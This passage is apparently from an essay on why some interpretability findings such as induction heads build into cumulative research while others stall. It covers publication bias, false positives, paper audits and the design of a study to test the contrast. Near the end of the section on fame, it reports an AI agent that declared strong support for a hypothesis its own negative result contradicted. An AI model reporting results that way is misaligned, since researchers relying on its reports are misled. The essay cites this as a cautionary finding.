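Social scientists have measured this kind of loss in a programme where they could trace almost every study. TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences), which the US National Science Foundation sponsors, runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 249 TESS experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers, emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found none, and recorded whether researchers thought their hypotheses had held up. They excluded seven studies that had appeared in book chapters and 21 whose result or fate they could not establish.

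Among the other 221 experiments, about 60 per cent of those with strong results were published, as were about half of those with mixed results. Only 20 per cent of those with null results, where most or all of the hypotheses failed, were published. Authors had never written up 65 per cent of the null results. Among the experiments they wrote up, the strength of the result had no significant relation to publication, so most of the loss happened before any editor saw a paper.

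Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen believed they could not publish it, even if they found it interesting, and nine had given it a lower priority than other work. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, and readers of those papers would not see the earlier null results.

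These rates do not transfer directly to interpretability. TESS experiments are expensive and hard to get approved, so researchers have a strong reason to publish whatever they find. A test of one attention head may take an afternoon, so a team loses little by leaving the result unpublished.

The TESS figures bear on whether failed clean projects are less visible than failed messy ones. A precise hypothesis about a head can fail outright, which resembles a null result, while a vague one is more likely to end in mixed evidence. Suppose every failed clean project gave a null result, every failed messy project gave a mixed one, and the TESS publication rates applied. Messy failures would then be 2.5 times as visible as clean ones. If successes were equally visible in both groups, the odds ratio in favour of clean findings would be 2.5 times too high. This is an extreme case, but it comes close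 to the threefold difference in visibility required in the earlier worked example.

There is also some evidence against unequal losses. Franco and colleagues found that the relation between results and publication did not vary with the researchers' publication record, their discipline or the date of the study. But they did not code how precise each hypothesis was, so they could not make the comparison that matters here.

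### Failures outside the usual record

Some researchers describe their failures in places that a survey of papers would miss. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is a forum post about independent research done during a sabbatical. An earlier study had found that language models use trigonometry to add numbers. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the researcher adapted the study's code to check whether models multiply in a similar way. This attempt is relevant to judging whether the addition finding led to further work. Even this list of failures is selective, because it includes only the projects that "still have something to say".

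In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe how such results are scattered across forums, chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers struggle to find them and some may disappear. In one example, a researcher tested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing, the method Redwood had used on induction heads. The test recovered only a fraction of the original effect, less than the published faithfulness score had suggested. The researcher reported this in a comment on a forum post and was unsure how to interpret the numbers. In an online discussion of another paper, about sparse autoencoders on randomised models, someone replied that people had already run the experiment at least three times.

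A failure can also disappear from the count because later work succeeds. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies of small networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects, such as carrying out one rotation after another. Chughtai and colleagues published one explanation in 2023, and Stander and colleagues published a conflicting one in 2024. Wu and colleagues then showed that both were partly right and that the results could not be compared because the studies had used different methods.

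Before the third paper, an observer might have listed the mechanism as a disputed finding. Afterwards, all three papers look like steps in a cumulative line of research. That description is fair, since people did learn more about the same mechanism, but the mistaken parts of the first two explanations no longer count as failures. Without the third paper, the same two studies might now serve as an example of a stalled field. Whether a finding counts as cumulative can therefore depend on whether anyone thought it worth correcting.

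The end of a line of research is hardest to count when nobody announces it. Google DeepMind did publish its negative results on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda explained his team's change of direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) announced that he was making a similar change because he cared more about a model's goals and beliefs than about how it stores a particular fact. These announcements concern a research programme and a career, whereas a person who stops studying one attention head has little reason to tell anyone. Other people can infer the end only from a gap in publication, which might also mean that a long project is still under way.

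### False successes

The published record may also look too successful because some of the successes are wrong. Psychologists have tried to measure the combined effect of missing failures and false successes by studying Registered Reports. In this format, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compares 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. Missing failures, false successes or both could explain the gap. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports more often when they doubt a hypothesis, which would widen the gap without any bias.

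Replication gives more direct evidence of false or exaggerated successes because it retests published results. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies but 36 per cent of the replications, and the replication effects were on average half as large. So many failures are hard to explain if the original results were mostly sound, although a single failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong.

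A missing failure removes a stalled case from the comparison with induction heads, while a false success enters the record as a finding and may stall later, when somebody checks it. If messy findings are false more often than clean ones, they will stall more often for that reason, and selection will not have caused that part of the contrast.

Interpretability methods can produce false successes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of statistical tests.

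Méloux and colleagues found something similar in BERT after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether a review was favourable. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicted this better than chance. One likely reason is that a random network still responds differently to different words, so a probe can use those differences even though the network has learned nothing.

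To avoid such results, they propose applying the same method to many random versions of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network, $T_b$ the score for random version $b$, and $B$ the number of random versions, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The numerator of the p-value is one plus the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network had to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5 per cent level.

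For the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. In a third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and the final layers passed. The test therefore removed some apparent discoveries and kept others. It did not show that BERT learns nothing about sentiment, since one random network that scored well by chance would be enough to make a layer fail, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

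Induction heads had a comparable control early on. Olsson and colleagues found none in their models at the start of training, whereas a test that gave high scores to any transformer would have found them there too. This supports the view that the attention pattern is a real product of training. Sparse autoencoders have fared worse on this point because they can yield plausible features even in untrained models. This difference favors the usual explanation, since a sharp test makes a false success easier to rule out.

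### Audits of interpretability papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, researchers often overwrite one part of a model's activations and, if the output changes, conclude that this part controls a behaviour. They are assuming that overwriting it did not open a route that the model normally leaves unused. In one study that Lin and Liu discuss, changing the activations along the expected direction had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The effect, though real, therefore did not show which direction the model normally uses.

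Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four lines of research, including the original papers on the indirect-object circuit and automated circuit discovery. One person coded all ten. None had a separate section on its causal assumptions, though six discussed some of those assumptions. The other four stated none. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The two that avoided this were both about weaknesses in the methods.

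Two coders then checked 30 papers, but saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They counted 19 papers as treating a score as causal support under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 under a looser one. The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but coders who read only abstracts could hardly have found one. The audit also makes at least one error, as it says Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder study used GPT-2, when the study used a one-layer model.

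The audit reasonably suggests that the omission is common, but it does little to explain the contrast. Neither of Anthropic's main papers on induction heads is among the ten. The paper on the indirect-object circuit, which led to a lot of later work, had much the same gaps as the others. Successful and stalled findings share this fault, so it cannot explain why only some of them stalled. Lin and Liu help explain why some failures are hard to see. They complain that when later work exposes a false assumption, the field treats it as a known hazard of the method instead of asking why the first paper had not stated the assumption.

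In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reran code as well as examining the text of papers. They built an AI agent to check 30 interpretability projects for coherence, reproducibility and generality. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, so these figures do not describe the published literature. The criteria were also strict, since a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, and one of the checks was for repetitive code.

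Among the ten human-written projects, one paper on erasing concepts from language models reported probing experiments and tests against attacks, but its public code included neither. Another project, on how models represent the beliefs of characters in a story, contained a file that would not open. Such gaps make it harder for others to build on the results, though they do not make the results wrong. Human checkers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project and often more than three hours on the human-written ones.

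### A proposal for continuous review

Lan and colleagues think the field needs a permanent place for this kind of checking. They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and others could comment on the work or continue it. Contributors would receive credit for small corrections, because checking other people's results currently brings little prestige. The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert the people following them.

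The plan is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited the users it depends on. A dated archive of abandoned attempts would make it much easier to estimate how often clean and messy projects fail. But contributions would be voluntary, and people might mostly review findings they had already heard of. If so, the archive would be more complete for induction heads than for an obscure head that one student studied for a month.

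### Fame, software and courses

Induction heads may also have attracted more work simply because researchers were very likely to hear about them. Anthropic published the finding, and Nanda's software library later made induction heads easy to score in dozens of open models. Lan and colleagues mention ARENA, a public training curriculum that teaches the field's experimental methods. If a course uses induction heads as an exercise, its students finish with a working test for them and an obvious idea for a first project.

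On this view, another finding might have done equally well with the same publicity and tools. But Anthropic also published an influential study of sparse autoencoders, and that publicity was not enough. An easy test was not enough for previous-token heads either, since much of the interest in them comes from induction. Perhaps a finding needs publicity, an easy test and a link to an important ability, all of which induction heads had.

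Software and courses could lead to later work on induction heads, for example if researchers study them because a library already includes a test for them. They could also result from existing interest, since programmers and teachers tend to choose topics that already interest people. Or a sharp signature could lead to later work through software and courses. A test that needs only random tokens is easy to write in a few lines of code, which then makes further studies easier.

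The last possibility makes the evidence easy to misread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 sharp findings and 20 of 100 vague ones get a ready-made detector. Suppose also that half of the findings with a detector become cumulative, compared with a tenth of those without one.

| Findings | With a detector: cumulative, total | Without a detector: cumulative, total | Overall success rate |
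|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 40, 80 | 2, 20 | 42% |
| Vague | 10, 20 | 8, 80 | 18% |

In this example, sharp findings succeed more than twice as often as vague ones. But if an analyst compares only findings that have a detector, both groups succeed half the time. The analyst would wrongly conclude that sharpness makes no difference, when it is the reason most of the detectors exist.

The same table could also arise if sharpness had no effect. Prominent laboratories might happen to publish more sharp findings and also have the staff to write detectors for whatever they publish. It would then be correct to compare findings with the same access to software, and the gap in overall success rates would be misleading. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know not only the numbers but also why and when somebody wrote each detector.

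The order of events fits the idea that the sharp signature led to follow-up work partly through software. The random-token test dates from 2021, before Nanda ran it on all those models. But Anthropic's prominence also came first, so the order does not rule out prominence as the explanation. Some of the later work did not need a ready-made detector. Singh and colleagues and D'Angelo and colleagues, for example, trained their own small models. Prominence may have led them to the subject, but the simplicity of the mechanism made their experiments and proofs possible.

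Citation counts would help only if researchers dated the citations and separated papers that add to knowledge of the mechanism from those that mention it in passing. Release notes and old course outlines could show whether detectors and exercises came before or after most of this work. A comparison within Anthropic's own papers would be better, because it would hold the laboratory's fame roughly constant. For example, the corrected diagram from 2021 included a head that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads. Researchers could count how many later studies examined such heads, and how many of those studies began only after someone had written a test.

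Fame can also make a finding look more secure than it is. Bai and colleagues had an AI agent try to replicate the indirect-object circuit. By the agent's own measure, its circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect it may have remembered the published result from its training data.

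## Predictions stated before the outcome was known

People can easily fit an explanation to a known success, so it matters when they first gave it. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in December 2021, and most of the outside work on them came after March 2022. Part of the usual explanation for their success predates that work, and the rest appeared alongside it.

### When each explanation appeared

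The appeal to ubiquity predates induction heads. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative. One, universality, was that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They wrote that universality "determines what form of circuits research makes sense". If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope these didn't change every year.

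People now use much the same argument to explain why work on induction heads continued. But Olah and colleagues were asking what kind of field interpretability could become, not which of its findings would last. They also thought research on circuits could continue even if universality proved false, and they described their own evidence for universality as anecdotal.

That evidence came from image classifiers. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors had both appeared in several networks of different design. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a region and coarse patterns on the other. Anyone in 2020 who used how widely a feature appeared to predict which finding would last would probably have picked one of these two.

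Olah and colleagues also wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists then found in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. In 2026, the University of Göttingen announced that researchers had found neurons in the visual cortex of mice that have two-part receptive fields and respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency. This looks like a good match for the six-year-old guess, and it supports the idea that some features are widespread. However, similar responses do not establish that the circuits are similar, and the finding provides little evidence about whether widespread features attract more research.

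The sharp-signature explanation is harder to trace. A search found no statement from before December 2021 that a sharp signature would make a finding cumulative. The closest is a 2020 argument by Olah and colleagues that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. They hoped that circuits could therefore become a foundation for the rest of interpretability. Their argument was for studying circuits in general, and it applies as much to curve detectors as to induction heads.

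When induction heads were announced, the team already had more evidence for their ubiquity and sharpness than its first paper contained. Elhage and colleagues promised a second paper showing that induction heads remained at least partly relevant in much larger models. Someone working on that paper commented on *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the release, that it would focus on the "induction bump", the visible change in the loss curve. The post's author had watched the videos released with the first paper and was already puzzled that large models gained no more from context after the bump than small ones did.

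The same post called induction heads the paper's "signature finding", so at least one reader picked them out early. The author praised the work mainly for looking for the building blocks of a model's computation, rather than for the ubiquity of induction heads or their sharp signature. The author also suggested follow-up questions, such as whether induction heads explain why language models get stuck in loops.

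The closest thing to an advance statement of the sharp-signature explanation came in March 2022, when Olsson and colleagues called the sudden change in training a possible "Rosetta stone" for connecting circuits with the way models learn. They called it "an ideal starting point" for such work because it was a concrete example that researchers could explore in small models, it took up only a small part of training, and it was linked to an ability that people were excited about.

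Later researchers, including Singh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, took up the subject. This is only modest evidence for the explanation, because Olsson and colleagues were recommending their own discovery, and a recommendation from a prominent laboratory can prompt the work it predicts. They also did not predict that findings without an abrupt start would stall. Trott proposed his criteria in September 2025, when he already knew that induction heads had succeeded.

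Before Anthropic published its 2024 paper on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, the researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things its work on sparse autoencoders might accomplish. He gave a probability of 99 per cent to the first, that people would inspect the inputs that activate features and judge whether they made sense. According to *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, the first three clearly happened and the others did not. The question was whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Sonnet. It resolved to "no".

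A list like this stops people from deciding afterwards that the easy items were the ones that mattered. But one person chose the items. They measured what a method could do, so sparse autoencoders could miss most of them and still lead to years of further research.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers can also set a standard in advance for a claim about a mechanism. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small two-layer transformer. The model took strings of three kinds of bracket and output, at each position, the type of bracket, how many were still open, and whether the string was valid so far. McCann trained five versions and used the first as the reference for the other four, after allowing for differences that don't affect behaviour, such as the order of the heads.

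| What the test compares | Threshold | First model | Other four models, each compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (average KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174: missed | Three passed; one missed at 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0: passed by construction | 0.26 to 0.30: all failed |
| Predicted and measured effects of overwriting components (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996: passed by construction | 0.52 to 0.69: all failed |
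| Predicted and measured losses from ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997: passed by construction | The same measurement as the row above |

McCann reported the first model's result on behaviour as a near miss, at 1.74 times the threshold, and did not loosen the standard. The main reason to set a threshold in advance is to prevent such loosening once the result is known. A researcher who had set no threshold could have called 0.000174 excellent agreement, and few readers would have objected.

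The thresholds did not prevent him from changing what he measured. He had planned to use the gradient at a single point to predict the effect of overwriting a component. The correlations between those predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, so all five models would have failed. He then switched to adding up gradients along a path. For a single model, that total must equal the measured effect, apart from small numerical errors, so the model will pass the test whatever it has learned.

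He also replaced a planned hand-written description of the algorithm with one derived from the first model's own weights, which is why the difference in weights is zero. He changed a training setting because the planned one would have made the threshold for behaviour impossible to meet. McCann discloses these changes and says that the first model's three passes are only checks on the software, but a reader who looked only at the thresholds would count three successes out of four.

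McCann drew the paper's main claim from the failures. He proposed that separately trained models represent the same information in rotated coordinates, so a sparse autoencoder trained on one model works on another after a single rotation. None of the four thresholds applied to this claim, but he did test it on new models, including nine versions of Pythia-70m, where the rotation restored most of the autoencoder's accuracy. He also predicted that the claim would hold for models with more than 10 billion parameters, which others can now check.

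Fixed thresholds also don't prevent researchers from choosing an easy subject, and McCann chose a model small enough for him to assign a function to every weight. Failures can still go unreported unless the plan is also public or the study is a Registered Report. And the thresholds help test whether a claim is true, while the contrast with stalled findings is about whether other people build on it.

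### A study that could test the contrast

To test the contrast, researchers would have to set the rules for a whole set of findings. They could begin by listing every claim about a mechanism in chosen journals, conferences and forums between, say, 2020 and September 2023. The list should exclude methods and include obscure forum posts as well as famous papers.

Coders would then read only what the discoverers had published at the time, with names, dates and citation counts removed. They would rate sharpness and ubiquity separately. For sharpness, they might ask whether the discoverers gave a test that clearly separated components with the mechanism from those without it. For ubiquity, they could count the model families and training runs where the discoverers had found the mechanism. That count leaves out models the discoverers hadn't tested, so the researchers should also run each finding's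 test on one common set of models.

Different coders would judge the outcomes. A finding might count as cumulative if at least two papers by people outside the original team established something new about the same mechanism within three years. The researchers should publish whatever rule they choose before anyone counts. Findings from September 2023 could now be judged by a three-year rule.

To limit the influence of fame, the researchers could match each sharp finding with a vague one from the same laboratory and about the same date. They should not match on whether a software library later included a test, since that may be part of how a sharp signature leads to follow-up.

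The required number of findings depends on the difference they want to detect. Suppose that 20 per cent of vague findings and 50 per cent of sharp ones become cumulative. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the two-sided 5 per cent level, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

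where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. With rates of 0.2 and 0.5, this gives about 38.5, or 39 findings per group after rounding up. A common correction for small samples raises it to 45. These figures treat the findings as independent. Matched pairs need a slightly different calculation, which gives 42 pairs if the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated and fewer if they tend to agree.

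A total of 78 findings sounds manageable, but less favourable assumptions, again with invented numbers, quickly make the study larger.

| Assumption | Findings per group |
|---|---|
| True rates of 20% and 50% | 39 |
| True rates of 20% and 35% | 138 |
| True rates of 20% and 50%, but coders put one finding in five in the wrong group | 110 |
| True rates of 20% and 50%, but findings come in related sets of four | 63 |

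Coding errors make the groups look more alike. If a fifth of each group belongs in the other, the observed rates become 26 and 44 per cent. This error rate is plausible, since the coders in Lin and Liu's audit often disagreed about simpler questions.

Anyone who knows the field will recognise famous findings such as induction heads from a description of what they do, even with every name removed. If coders give higher sharpness ratings to the successes they recognise, they will create the contrast they are supposed to test. Suppose the sharp and vague groups each contain 39 findings, 14 of them successful, so that sharpness makes no difference. If coders move four of the successful vague findings into the sharp group, the success rates become 42 per cent for sharp findings and 29 per cent for vague ones.

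The researchers could use coders from outside the field, ask them after each rating whether they recognised the finding, and check whether recognition goes with higher ratings. This would be better than dropping every finding that a coder recognises, which would remove mostly successes. To measure hindsight labelling directly, they could also repeat Fischhoff's experiment by telling some coders that a finding succeeded and others that it failed. Language models would be poor substitutes for human coders because their training data probably covers the famous findings and how they turned out.

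Shared origins are harder to deal with. Many findings come from GPT-2 Small, and a few laboratories produced a large share of them. Some findings are also parts of others, as previous-token heads are of the induction circuit, so one line of research could count as two successes. If $m$ findings share an origin and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the required sample grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. The last row of the table uses sets of four and a correlation of 0.2, which gives a factor of 1.6. This formula applies when all the findings in a set fall in the same group. If a set contains both sharp and vague findings, comparing them within the set can recover some of the lost precision.

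A null result from a study of this size could make a very large effect of sharpness unlikely but could not rule out a useful one. If 35 per cent of the findings in each of two groups of 39 became cumulative, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −21 to +21 percentage points. It would also be hard to separate the effect of sharpness from that of ubiquity if most findings had both or neither.

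The best protection against hindsight would be to rate findings as researchers announce them and check the outcomes three years later. The ratings would have to stay sealed until then, because a public list of promising findings might influence what people choose to study.
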